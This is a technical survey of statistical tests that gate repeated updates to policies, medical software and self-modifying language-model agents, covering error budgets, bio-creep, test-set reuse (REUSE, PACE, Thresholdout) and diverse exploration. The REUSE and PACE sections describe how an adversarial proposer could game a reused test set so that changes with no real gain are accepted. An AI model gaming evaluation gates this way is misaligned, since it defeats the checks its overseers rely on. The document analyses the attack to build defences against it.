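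If the error levels have a finite sum and the amount of data per test never grows, the run eventually stops producing updates. With at most 512 observations of +1 or −1, a test's power is at most 2⁵¹² times its error level. The expected number of acceptances over an infinite run is therefore finite, but this bound is too large to be useful for predicting when the updates will stop.

An owner who can wait a little longer before each decision can avoid losing power because of the budget by collecting more data per test. A formula in the same paper, for a test with a fixed sample size, shows that 1,800 observations are enough to detect a gain of 0.10 with 80% power at an error level of 0.05. The tenth test needs about 3,300 observations and the 52nd about 4,200, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

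Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, found the same logarithmic growth in a different application. Their "analysts" are language-model programs that analyze data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. An update could make the analyst more likely to claim an effect that does not exist. Before each deployment, a validator therefore runs the new version on freshly simulated datasets without a real effect and computes an upper confidence bound on its rate of false claims. The new version goes into use only if this bound is low enough in every simulated scenario. The error budget for the r-th update is proportional to 1/r², so the budgets again have a finite sum.

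Sun and colleagues also convert the run-wide guarantee into one for each later decision. They want a false-claim rate of at most 5% and allow a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a bad version. Even if a bad version made a false claim every time, it would add at most half a percentage point to the overall rate. The limit for each version is therefore 4.52% rather than 5%.

The tests covered drug equivalence studies and experiments with new features in a shopping app, with 20 runs of ten updates for each. Without validation, the rate of false claims reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the app experiments. With validation, it was at most 4.5% and 4.4%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power that an ideal choice of valid updates would have given. Ten updates are too few to observe much loss of power. The method also depends on simulated data that is easy to generate and in which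 the right answer is known, while the advertising company has to wait for real visitors.

The room for improvement also shrinks. Suppose the current policy has an expected return of 0.60 and a candidate has 0.65. To show that the candidate beats the initial policy's 0.32, the margin between the estimate and its lower bound can be up to 0.33. To show that it beats the current policy, the margin must be below 0.05, which takes about 44 times as much data if the returns have the same variance in both cases.

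*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a performance ceiling from this effect for agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. The paper's rule accepts a change only if its gains on tasks where the agent had failed outweigh the largest permitted loss on tasks where it had succeeded, plus the measurement error. Suppose the agent succeeds on 96% of tasks, the rule permits an average change of 0.02 on those tasks, and the measurement errors sum to 0.03. The rule can then confirm an improvement only while performance is below 1 − 0.96 × 0.02 − 0.03, or about 95.1%. The agent already exceeds that level, so the rule cannot confirm even real improvements. A rule that measures each candidate's own losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, can confirm improvements at higher performance levels.

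Each accepted update comes with a lower bound on its gain over the version in use at the time. If the error probabilities of all steps sum to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the total improvement over the run is at least the sum of these lower bounds. For example, three accepted updates with bounds of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.005 would guarantee a total gain of at least 0.035 with that probability, even though each update influenced the next. Every acceptance requires fresh reference data, because the next candidate has to beat a different version.

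An accepted update can prevent later ones. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first change leaves the agent with no chance of generating another acceptable one. The same could happen with a policy that earns more by showing one advertisement almost all the time, because there would then be very little data on the alternatives.

### Losses that every test permits

Performance can also decline without any test errors if the safety standard allows a new policy to be slightly worse than the current one. With a permitted loss of 0.01 per update, 30 updates can lower the expected return from 0.60 to 0.30. A smaller δ would not prevent this decline, because every test would have been correct.

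Small losses can also add up across drug trials, a problem researchers call bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is at most a stated margin worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the drugs can get worse step by step.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in software that helps doctors diagnose patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had so far approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and was considering rules that would let manufacturers update their software without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues expected the risk to be greater than with drugs, because software is easy to change and a manufacturer can see earlier results before proposing the next version.

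One simulation tracked a diagnostic model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose. Each update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one fell. Every update was acceptable compared with the model before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. At this rate, a model that started with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% would be down to 77% and 79% after 16 updates.

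This decline happened consistently under a rule that compared each new model only with the latest approved one. It can happen even when manufacturers act in good faith. Feng and colleagues mention manufacturers who simplify a model to make it cheaper or easier to interpret, and developers who repeatedly overfit to their training data.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Comparing every candidate with the original model prevents this kind of decline but does not protect later gains. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The rule that used the original model as a fixed baseline performed like one that approved everything, because even the worse models were acceptable compared with the original. The moving-baseline rule, which had failed in the other simulation, had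 the best average performance in this one.

Feng and colleagues therefore propose that a new model must be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. The table below compares the possible rules, assuming no test makes an error. The initial policy has an expected return of 0.60, and the last column assumes the policy has already improved to 0.80.

| A new policy must be | Lowest possible return after 30 updates from 0.60 | Lowest possible return after 30 more updates from 0.80 |
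|---|---|---|
| at least as good as the initial policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| at most 0.01 worse than the current policy | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| at most 0.01 worse than every accepted policy | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| at least as good as the current policy | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The last rule gives the strongest protection, but it rejects almost every candidate that is only as good as the current policy, even if the owner wants the change for another reason, such as lower cost. Comparing a candidate with every accepted policy allows such changes while limiting the total loss to 0.01.

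These extra comparisons do not use up more of the error budget. Feng and colleagues test a candidate against the oldest approved model first and move on to the next only if it passes, running every comparison at the full error level. A bad candidate is approved only if it passes a comparison it should fail, so adding comparisons can only make a wrong approval less likely.

Thomas suggests that a Daedalus user who wants a moving baseline set ρ₋ to the estimated performance of either the latest policy or the best policy found so far. The best policy is the safer reference if the standard permits a small loss, because that baseline does not fall when the current policy gets worse. The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high, which makes the test stricter than intended.

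Feng and colleagues offer two alternatives to a guarantee that covers the whole run, because the budget for an unlimited run keeps shrinking until hardly any update can pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. The first alternative limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses part of the budget when it begins, and that part becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past, so the tests do not become stricter as the run goes on. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in a window of about 15 rounds. With weekly tests, that limit allows fewer than one bad approval a year on average.

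The second alternative limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so the manufacturer gains more budget with each proven improvement. An improvement counts only if it is better than the last proven one, which prevents a manufacturer from earning budget by switching back and forth between two equivalent models. Both alternatives prevented bio-creep in the simulation with steadily declining models. A hospital that cannot tolerate a single bad policy would still need the run-wide guarantee. All of these procedures control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020).

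### A moving baseline in automated driving

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, applied the HCPI test to a simulated car and made each accepted policy the new baseline. The current policy drives 39 trajectories, 13 for training and 26 for testing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning method, produces the candidate. The candidate replaces the current policy if the 90% lower confidence bound on its performance, computed with BCa, exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The method discards all data after it accepts a candidate. If it rejects the candidate, it keeps the data, adds 39 more trajectories and trains the candidate further.

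This design permits no deliberate loss, so there are no permitted losses to add up through bio-creep. Like Daedalus, it also keeps old test data from influencing later candidates. Hu and colleagues claim "monotonic performance enhancement", meaning that the policy never gets worse, but the test does not guarantee this.

The test does not account for error in the baseline, which is a point estimate of the current policy's performance from the test set. If that estimate is too low by chance, a worse candidate can pass. If the candidate is exactly as good as the current policy, and the two estimates are independent with equal standard errors, the candidate would pass about 18% of the time instead of 10%. In this method both estimates come from the same trajectories, so they tend to be too high or too low together. If their correlation is above one half, the candidate passes less than 10% of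 the time. The actual error rate therefore depends on how similar the two policies are, and Hu and colleagues do not calculate it. A test of the difference (w − 1)R would remove this uncertainty.

The 90% confidence level also applies to each test separately. If each test has a 10% chance of error, the union bound on the probability of at least one error reaches 100% after ten tests. If 20 candidates in a row are no better than the current policy and each independently has a 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 88%. A claim that performance never falls requires a limit on the total error probability across all tests. Such a limit would be hard to meet here, because BCa would have to estimate an extreme percentile from as few as 26 trajectories.

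The experiments included a truck that cuts in 15 meters ahead of the car and a vehicle that brakes hard 10 meters ahead. In both, the new method's learning curve rose steadily, while the curve for ordinary PPO fluctuated. The new method's final return was 44.7% higher than PPO's in the first case and 108.2% higher in the second. Gains this large suggest that the test filtered out many harmful updates. A rising curve is weaker evidence that no accepted policy was worse than the one before it. Checking that would require running each accepted policy and its predecessor for many additional episodes and counting how often the return fell.

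## Using the same test set for many updates

An error budget protects a long run of updates only if no candidate depends on the data that test it. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect new test data for every candidate, but that is slow. The advertising company records about 20,000 test trajectories a week, so collecting the data for a candidate that needs 60,000 would take three weeks, and the company would then discard them. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) add that a new dataset for each change may be impractical when most changes are minor or follow one another quickly.

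Reusing a test set invalidates an ordinary test because earlier results shape later candidates, which then depend partly on the data used to test them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the problem with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the same test set was over 63%, because the variables' slight chance correlations with the label added up.

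Sun and colleagues, whose method REUSE uses one fixed test set for many updates, separate three sources of error: picking the best of several candidates, repeating the test in later rounds, and adapting to earlier results. The first two cause errors even with fresh data, and dividing the error budget among the tests controls both. The third comes from reusing the test data. Dividing the budget among 52 planned tests doesn't remove it, because each test is still valid only if its candidate doesn't depend on that data.

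### Limiting what each query reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, or test set. The analyst can access the test data only through their main algorithm, Thresholdout. When the analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the training accuracy with the test accuracy. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, such as 0.04, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the test accuracy with random noise added and deducts one unit from an overfitting budget. It also adds noise to the tolerance, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout gave the analyst a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

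The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probabilities of the answers. Differentially private answers contain little information about the particular test set, so later candidates can't fit it closely. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size.

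The theorem's constants are large. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that 52 answers are all within 0.05 of the truth, and sets the overfitting budget at ten. The theorem requires about 51 million test records, but about 1,500 would be enough if the company fixed all 52 questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used smaller values that the theorem does not cover.

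The same paper also has a simpler argument, which generalizes the history count that gave a crude limit for Daedalus2. If an analyst has received k bits from the test set, at most 2ᵏ candidates could come next. So if a test wrongly passes any fixed candidate with probability at most β, it wrongly passes the next one with probability at most 2ᵏβ. The count is much smaller if the analyst receives only yes-or-no answers and one of the two answers is rare.

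Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, apply this to a scientist who stops after finding one or a few true hypotheses. The scientist sees only "true" or "false" for each hypothesis, not a p-value. Until a hypothesis passes, every answer is "false", so testing hypotheses one at a time is no riskier than testing a list written in advance. Daedalus can keep its test set after a rejection for the same reason. But a company that keeps updating its policy after the first success also has to account for what each acceptance reveals about the test set.

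### How REUSE spreads the error budget over possible histories

REUSE draws a test set of n tasks before the search begins. In each round, a proposer, such as a language model, suggests K candidates. REUSE runs every candidate and the current system on all n tasks, and reports to the proposer only which candidate, if any, it accepted. The proposer can use separate development data freely.

Suppose REUSE has accepted p candidates before round t. Write C(t−1, p) for the number of ways to choose p of the t−1 earlier rounds. Each acceptance could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ possible histories. Once the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, each history determines the current system and the next K candidates without any further use of the test data. Comparing them on the test set is then an ordinary test. REUSE gives each comparison the level

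δₜ,ₚ = α wₜ vₚ / [C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹], with wₜ = 1/[t(t+1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)].

Summing this level over all histories with p acceptances and all K candidates gives α wₜ vₚ, and these terms sum to at most α over all t and p. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a real improvement on the version it replaced.

In round 10, with α = 0.05, two earlier acceptances and one candidate per round, w₁₀ is 1/110, v₂ is 1/12, and the acceptances could have fallen in 36 different pairs of rounds. The test level under REUSE is therefore 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. The fresh-data schedule α/[t(t+1)] would give a level of 0.00045, so REUSE is 432 times stricter. But in large samples, a test at the stricter level needs only about twice as much data to keep the same margin between the estimate and the lower bound. The owner therefore needs one test set about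 twice as large as each of the ten sets that the fresh-data schedule would require.

Reusing the test set lowers the test level very little after rejections and more after acceptances. If REUSE has accepted nothing, only one history is possible, and with one candidate per round the level is half that of the fresh-data schedule, however many rounds have passed. In round 52, after five acceptances, about 2.3 million histories are possible. REUSE groups histories by their number of acceptances because this is still far fewer than the 2⁵¹ sequences of yes-or-no decisions.

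For tasks with a pass-or-fail outcome, REUSE uses a sign test, which counts only the tasks where one system succeeds and the other fails. A candidate that is no better than the current system wins each of these with probability at most one half, so the test is exact at any sample size. If the two systems differ on 40 tasks, the candidate needs 26 wins to pass a plain 5% test and 31 to pass the tenth test of the fresh-data schedule. In the worked case it needs 36, because the experiments split each significance level equally between the sign test and a lower bound on the size of the gain.

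Returning scores would make the number of possible histories much larger. If the proposer received a result rounded to one of 100 values after every round, there would be 100⁹ possible histories by round 10. The test would then need about eight times as much data, instead of twice as much, to keep the same margin as a test on fresh data.

Sun and colleagues show that a hostile proposer can learn enough about the test set from decisions alone to defeat a lenient test. The proposer attaches a random change with no true effect to each small improvement. An acceptance is then evidence that the random change happens to score well on this test set. After enough acceptances, the proposer combines the random changes that were accepted into one candidate, which scores well but has no real gain. If the test gets stricter too slowly as acceptances accumulate, the probability of a false acceptance tends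 to 1. The proof covers a class of threshold rules for numerical scores, so it does not establish that every pass-or-fail test must be as strict as REUSE.

Counting histories, like the Bonferroni correction, can be wasteful when candidates are similar. The procedures of Feng and colleagues account for the correlation between successive changes. In their empirical analyses, the procedures approved substantially more beneficial changes than earlier methods while still controlling the error rate.

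The stricter levels determine how small an improvement REUSE can detect. If d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the current system have different outcomes, the smallest reliably detectable gain is approximately

Δₘᵢₙ = √(2d ln(2/δₜ,ₚ) / n).

With d = 0.10 and the level from the worked case, this is about 3.8 percentage points for 2,000 test tasks and 1.7 points for 10,000. REUSE will usually reject smaller gains, even when they are real.

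### Zero false acceptances on Covertype

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings in each of 200 rounds. The experiment had 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples and 30 with 10,000. They counted an acceptance as false if the change did not raise accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

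| Acceptance rule | False / all acceptances, n = 2,000 | Final gain (points) | False / all acceptances, n = 10,000 | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest test score, editing the current system | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Highest test score, editing one of the four best systems so far | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| A 5% test for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
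| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

The share of false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7% (89 of 429) to zero. Dividing the budget equally also produced no false acceptances, even though it doesn't account for adaptation. But REUSE made faster progress than equal division, especially with the smaller test set.

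Much of that advantage probably came from screening. REUSE first checked its candidates on 20,000 development examples and used the test set only for promising ones. In later runs with 2,000 test examples, it used the test set about four times per run. With four tests of one candidate each, there are at most eight possible histories before the last test, so the experiment was a weak test of the counting argument. A variant that tested one candidate in every round also made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the equal division.

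The test mattered when screening was weak. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and let through any candidate that looked even slightly better on it. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that had no real gain and accepted 47 others. Without the test, the same procedure falsely accepted six candidates. These results support the method, but the guarantee still depends on the proof. A method that made an error in one run out of ten would have about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without an error.

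With 2,000 examples, the lower bounds on progress from individual changes added up to 0.92 points per run on average, well below the actual gain of 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one gave a higher bound of 3.10, because this subtracts only one margin instead of one for every accepted change.

### What PACE's test controls

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a betting test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. It runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and ignores problems where both succeed or both fail. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar, and their wealth grows by half whenever the new prompt wins and falls by half whenever it loses. PACE accepts the new prompt if the wealth reaches $20 and rejects it if the problems run out first. Because the test is an e-process, PACE can check the wealth after every problem and still wrongly accept a given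 candidate with probability at most 5%.

In the experiments, small language models answered mathematics and science questions, and each run tested every change on the same 40 problems. In one set of mathematics runs, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Accepting every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run, and a check on 120 other problems classed 72% to 100% of those changes as false improvements. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, as did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems. Each setting had only three runs, so the results show the danger of accepting changes without a statistical test more clearly than they show PACE's error rate.

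Sun and colleagues object that such guarantees assume the candidates are independent of the test data. Suppose the current prompt fails on eight of the 40 problems, and a proposer with access to those results adds hints for exactly those eight. If the new prompt wins on all eight and ties on the rest, the gambler's wealth reaches 1.5⁸, or $25.63, and PACE accepts the prompt, even though it may be useless on new problems. Being free to stop at any time doesn't prevent this, because the outcome of the bets was predictable before the first one.

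ZayxShawn states that the guarantee holds for each candidate separately and leaves the effect of reusing the problems across rounds as an empirical question. The paper rejects a correction across rounds because one such method missed a real improvement in some settings. The Covertype comparison does not settle the disagreement, because the 5% test that Sun and colleagues call "PACE-style" is a fixed-sample test, not PACE's betting test.

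### Policies that decide who collects the test data

REUSE and PACE evaluate modified classifiers and agents by running them on the test tasks. The advertising company can't show last week's visitors different advertisements, so it has to judge a candidate policy by importance sampling. The sign test then fails. In the earlier three-step example, seven of every eight recorded trajectories had a weight below 1. If every return were the same, the candidate would appear to lose on those seven even though it performed as well as the old policy.

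The company would need a bound on the mean that stays valid at error probabilities near one in a million. The CI approach and a betting-based bound are both suitable, although for the betting-based bound, the gambler in the worked case would have to turn $1 into about $950,000.

REUSE's theorem requires a test set drawn before the search begins, but the test set in Daedalus2 grows every round, and each acceptance can change which policy records the next trajectories. The counting argument can probably be extended to this case by imagining a separate run for every possible sequence of accept-or-reject decisions, with the decisions fixed in advance regardless of the test results. In each imagined run, these decisions and the training data determine which policies run and which candidate comes next, so the test trajectories are a fair sample for judging that candidate. The real run matches the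 imagined run with the same decisions, so a wrong acceptance in the real run is also a test error in that imagined run. The probabilities of a test error in each imagined run add up to at most α.

Sun and colleagues do not prove this extension, and Daedalus2 would have to change to meet its conditions. The company would have to predict the listed policies' returns from training data alone, as Daedalus does, because predictions from test data reveal more than a yes-or-no test result. Its engineers also could not look at the lower bounds of rejected candidates, because seeing that a candidate nearly passed could influence what they try next.

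Keeping old test data could be worthwhile even with the stricter levels. In the earlier example with acceptances in rounds 3 and 5, Daedalus tests its sixth candidate on 80 trajectories, at a level of 0.0021 under the two-level budget. Daedalus2 with history counting would use 480 trajectories at a level of about 0.00001. If the weighted returns vary equally in old and new data and the cut-off is the same, the CI approach's margin is about 46% narrower with the larger set.

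Importance sampling can reverse this result. Half of those 480 trajectories come from the initial policy, and their importance weights become more extreme as the candidates differ more from that policy. If the average variance over the whole test set is more than about 3.4 times that of the newest 80 trajectories, using only those 80 makes the variance term of the margin smaller. With long trajectories, this could happen after a few updates.

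## Choosing the policies that collect the next batch

The usefulness of a batch depends on the policy that collected it. Suppose the advertising company wants to test a candidate that shows advertisement B to 90% of visitors. If the current policy shows B to only 10%, the expected squared importance weight for one decision is 8.1. If it shows B to half of them, the expected squared weight is 1.64. When every return equals 1, the variance of a weighted return is 7.1 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so the test needs about 11 times as much data from the policy that rarely shows B.

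Data from an improved policy tighten the bounds on even better policies, as Thomas and colleagues found with Daedalus2, but only if those policies resemble the one in use. The company could learn more by showing both advertisements equally often, but if B is worse, half the week's visitors would see the worse advertisement. HCPI ignores the value of information when it searches for a candidate. Laroche and Tachet des Combes warn that safety can harm long-run performance over many batches because it penalizes exploration.

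### Paying a limited price for better data

One solution is to limit how much expected reward the owner gives up. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) requires the behavior policy to keep at least a fraction α of the production policy's expected reward. For a single decision with unknown rewards between 0 and 1, the behavior policy must therefore take every action at least α times as often as the production policy does. If it took an action less often than that, and only that action had a nonzero reward, its expected reward would fall below the limit.

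If the production policy shows A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%, and α is 0.9, the behavior policy must show A to at least 81% and B to at least 9%. The company can show B to the remaining 10%, which raises B's share to 19%. The candidate that prefers B then needs less than half as much data as before, and the batch earns at most 10% less than it would have under the production policy. This limit holds for all possible rewards, so it needs no statistical test.

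*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) derives the behavior policy that minimizes the variance of a performance estimate under a safety constraint. The resulting estimate is unbiased and has lower variance than one from running the evaluated policy itself. *SaVeR* (2024) addresses the same problem for environments with few enough states to list in a table, and requires the expected return during data collection to stay close to the baseline policy's.

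Both methods require knowing in advance which policy will be evaluated. A company whose last candidate narrowly failed could use either method to collect data for retesting it. The retest would have to use only the new trajectories, because the old test data would have influenced how the company collected them. Usually, though, the next candidate does not exist until the batch is complete.

### Diverse exploration

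Cohen and colleagues designed diverse exploration for this situation. The method runs several different policies at once, each of which has passed a safety test. It relies on complex problems often having many policies of similar quality that act differently.

Suppose two policies have passed, one that shows A to 80% of visitors and one that shows B to 80%. The next candidates could go further in either direction. If every return is 1, the variance of a single weighted return is:

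| Source of the batch | Candidate showing A to 90% | Candidate showing B to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy that favors A | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| Only the policy that favors B | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| Half from each | 1.56 | 1.56 |

A batch collected with one policy makes it easy to confirm candidates similar to that policy and hard to confirm others that are just as good. Splitting the batch equally between the policies gives both candidates the same chance of being confirmed. Cohen and colleagues prove that an equal split gives the same average variance as the owner would get, on average, by running one of the policies picked at random. They also prove that when the next candidates are unknown, an equal split has the best worst case for making the variances equal.

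The split therefore allows a wider range of candidates to pass, but it doesn't make the average candidate easier to confirm. Computing the weights differently would achieve both here. If the company picks one of the two policies at random for each visitor, it can compute the weights as if a single policy showed each advertisement half of the time, and both variances fall to 0.64.

Each round of diverse exploration has five steps:

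1. The method divides the round's trajectories equally among the deployed policies. It puts a fifth of each policy's trajectories in the training set and the rest in the test set.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on the average recorded return in the whole test set, without importance weights. This bound is the round's baseline.
3. It trains several candidates. One learns from the full training set, and each of the others learns from a version resampled with replacement. The resampling takes place separately within each past round, so that every round stays represented.
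4. It applies a t-test to every candidate, using the whole test set and a correction for the number of candidates.
5. It deploys every candidate that passes. If none passes, the current policies run for another round.

The baseline rises over time, but it lags behind the policies in use because the test set still contains trajectories from the earliest rounds. Suppose four rounds of 40 trajectories have average returns of 0.32, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56, and the returns have a standard deviation of 0.2. The test set average is 0.44, with a lower bound of about 0.41. A candidate with an expected return of 0.45 would count as good, although the policies in use average 0.56.

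### What false discovery rate control promises

Diverse exploration corrects for testing several candidate policies by limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. This share counts as zero in a round that accepts none.

The method uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It computes a p-value for each of the r candidates, which is the smallest error level at which the candidate would pass its test. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kδ/r, and accepts the k candidates with the smallest p-values.

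For five candidates and δ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.013, 0.024, 0.038 and 0.20, the procedure accepts four candidates. The Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every candidate, would accept only one.

The procedure accepts more policies than Bonferroni because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose ten of 20 candidates are good enough to always pass, the other ten fall just short of the baseline, and the tests are independent. The expected share of bad policies among those accepted is at most 2.5%, well within the 5% limit, but the probability of accepting at least one bad policy is about 24%, compared with at most 5% under Bonferroni. The guarantee is strongest when every candidate is bad. Accepting any policy then makes the share 100%, so the probability of accepting at least one can be no more than 5%.

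Whether limiting the false discovery rate is enough depends on whom an error harms. The accepted policies collect equal shares of the next batch, so limiting the rate to 5% means that on average at most 5% of the batch's trajectories come from newly accepted bad policies. HCPI has the same average limit, since it has at most a 5% chance of collecting the whole batch with a bad policy. The advertising company might prefer diverse exploration, which spreads the same risk more evenly. A hospital that regards every bad treatment policy as a serious failure would need the Bonferroni correction.

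The limit also depends on how the candidates' estimates are related. The proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but here all the candidates share one test set, and a sample that raises the estimate for a policy favoring A may lower the estimate for one favoring B. Without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed limit for five candidates is 11.4% instead of 5%, and this still assumes that the t-test's p-values are accurate. Like the other per-update guarantees, it applies to one round at a time.

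### How much the extra policies helped

Cohen and colleagues compared diverse exploration with a version that trains, tests and deploys one candidate per round. They tested both on a four-by-four grid with an added diagonal move, Mountain Car, and Acrobot, in which a program swings up a two-link pendulum. Each candidate was mixed with an earlier policy, which contributed 30% of the action probabilities in the grid and 90% in the other two problems. When the earlier policy contributed less, diverse exploration still did better in Mountain Car and Acrobot but needed significantly more rounds.

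The grid experiment had 50 runs with 40 trajectories per round. Diverse exploration had a higher average return than the single-policy version from the seventh round on, and finished at 0.73 compared with 0.65. Diverse exploration confirmed an optimal policy in every run, after 16 rounds on average instead of 22, and so used 240 fewer trajectories. In five of its runs, the single-policy version never found an optimal policy.

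The advantage was largest in the grid, where total return over all rounds was 11.7% higher, compared with 5.3% in Mountain Car and 3.1% in Acrobot. This fits the limits that Cohen and colleagues describe. The grid has 64 optimal policies, which gives the method plenty of diversity to use, whereas a problem with essentially one good solution offers little. Diversity also declines as policies approach the optimum.

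Diverse exploration also tested more candidates per round, which gave it more chances to find one that passed, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of diverse data. A version that tests several candidates but deploys only the best would separate the two effects. The share of policies that the method wrongly declared safe was well below 5% in all experiments, but this does not measure how often a round deployed at least one bad policy.

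### When the size of the next batch depends on the policy

So far we have assumed that the company gets 25,000 episodes a week whatever it shows its visitors. Laroche and Tachet des Combes drop this assumption. In their model, each user brings a random number of users to the next batch, counting themselves if they return. This number depends only on the user's latest experience and has an upper limit. They also assume that the policy eventually converges.

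If each user brings g users on average under the final policy, the population changes by a factor of about g per batch. With weekly batches and 25,000 initial visitors, a g of 0.98 would leave about 8,700 after a year, while a g of 1.02 would produce about 70,000. Laroche and Tachet des Combes show that when g is at most 1, the population almost surely dies out, unless every user brings exactly one. When g is above 1, the population grows geometrically with positive probability, and otherwise dies out because, by chance, early users bring too few users.

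Bad luck matters most when there are few users. Suppose each patient of a new clinic brings two patients to the next batch with probability 55% and none otherwise, so that g is 1.1. A clinic that starts with ten patients has a 13% chance of eventually losing them all. If it starts with 100, the chance is practically zero.

A safe update, which protects current performance, is preferable when g is above 1 but the population is small, because one bad batch could end the process. If g is below 1, the population is certain to decline under the current policy, so a risky change may be the only way to keep the process going. The owner can estimate g between batches by observing how users' experiences affect whether they come back.

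Growth multiplies losses as well as gains. Laroche and Tachet des Combes therefore rank a positive expected return first, survival and growth second, and the highest possible return third. The ranking assumes an owner with logarithmic utility, who values each doubling of a large total gain about equally. They also note that a product can be so good that it fails to bring in future customers, which is why planned obsolescence exists. A safety test on expected return would not detect a policy that earns more per visit but drives visitors away. The company could add a second requirement, with its own test, for how often visitors come back.

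They advise running a portfolio of policies that includes a safe earlier one. Suppose g is 1.02 under the old policy and 0.51 under a new one. If every visitor in a batch of 25,000 gets the new policy, the next batch has 12,750. If only a tenth of them do, the next batch has about 24,200, and the company can still use the 2,500 trajectories recorded under the new policy to evaluate it without importance weights. The advice limits the damage from a bad policy but includes no confidence test for admitting a policy to the portfolio. The model also leaves out limits on the number of potential users and the effect of a service's reputation on people who have never used it.

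### Staying close to the data instead of testing

Diverse exploration tests every new policy before it runs. Several other growing-batch methods have no such test and rely on keeping new policies close to earlier behavior.

Najib and colleagues combine closeness with diversity for industrial control. Their method learns a model of the plant from all the data collected so far and trains ten policies on simulated trajectories. The training objective rewards good performance and a large distance between the two most similar trajectories. Using the average distance instead would allow nine nearly identical policies and one outlier. All ten policies then run on the plant to collect the next batch.

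Methods for choosing the policies that collect the next batch use two main safety mechanisms. One penalizes actions that are unlikely under an estimate of the policies that produced the data. The other builds limits into the policy so that chosen variables, such as a machine's velocity, stay within bounds set by experts. The second mechanism requires actions to affect those variables in a known linear way.

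On the Industrial Benchmark simulator, the version with fixed bounds started from data with an average cost of 216.5. After four rounds, the cost was 182.7 with diversity and 188.9 without it. The standard errors were 1.2 and 4.8, so the difference is weak evidence for diversity. With the penalty on unlikely actions, the cost after three rounds was 194.0 with diversity and 196.8 without it, and the standard error without diversity was even larger.

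These costs are for only one of the ten policies. Najib and colleagues exempt that policy from the diversity objective so that one trained only for reward and safety is always available. The other nine also run on the plant, but the results do not report their costs. The penalty can also drift over many rounds, as a moving baseline can. As diverse policies add unusual actions to the data, those actions become more likely under the estimate, and the penalty permits still more unusual ones.

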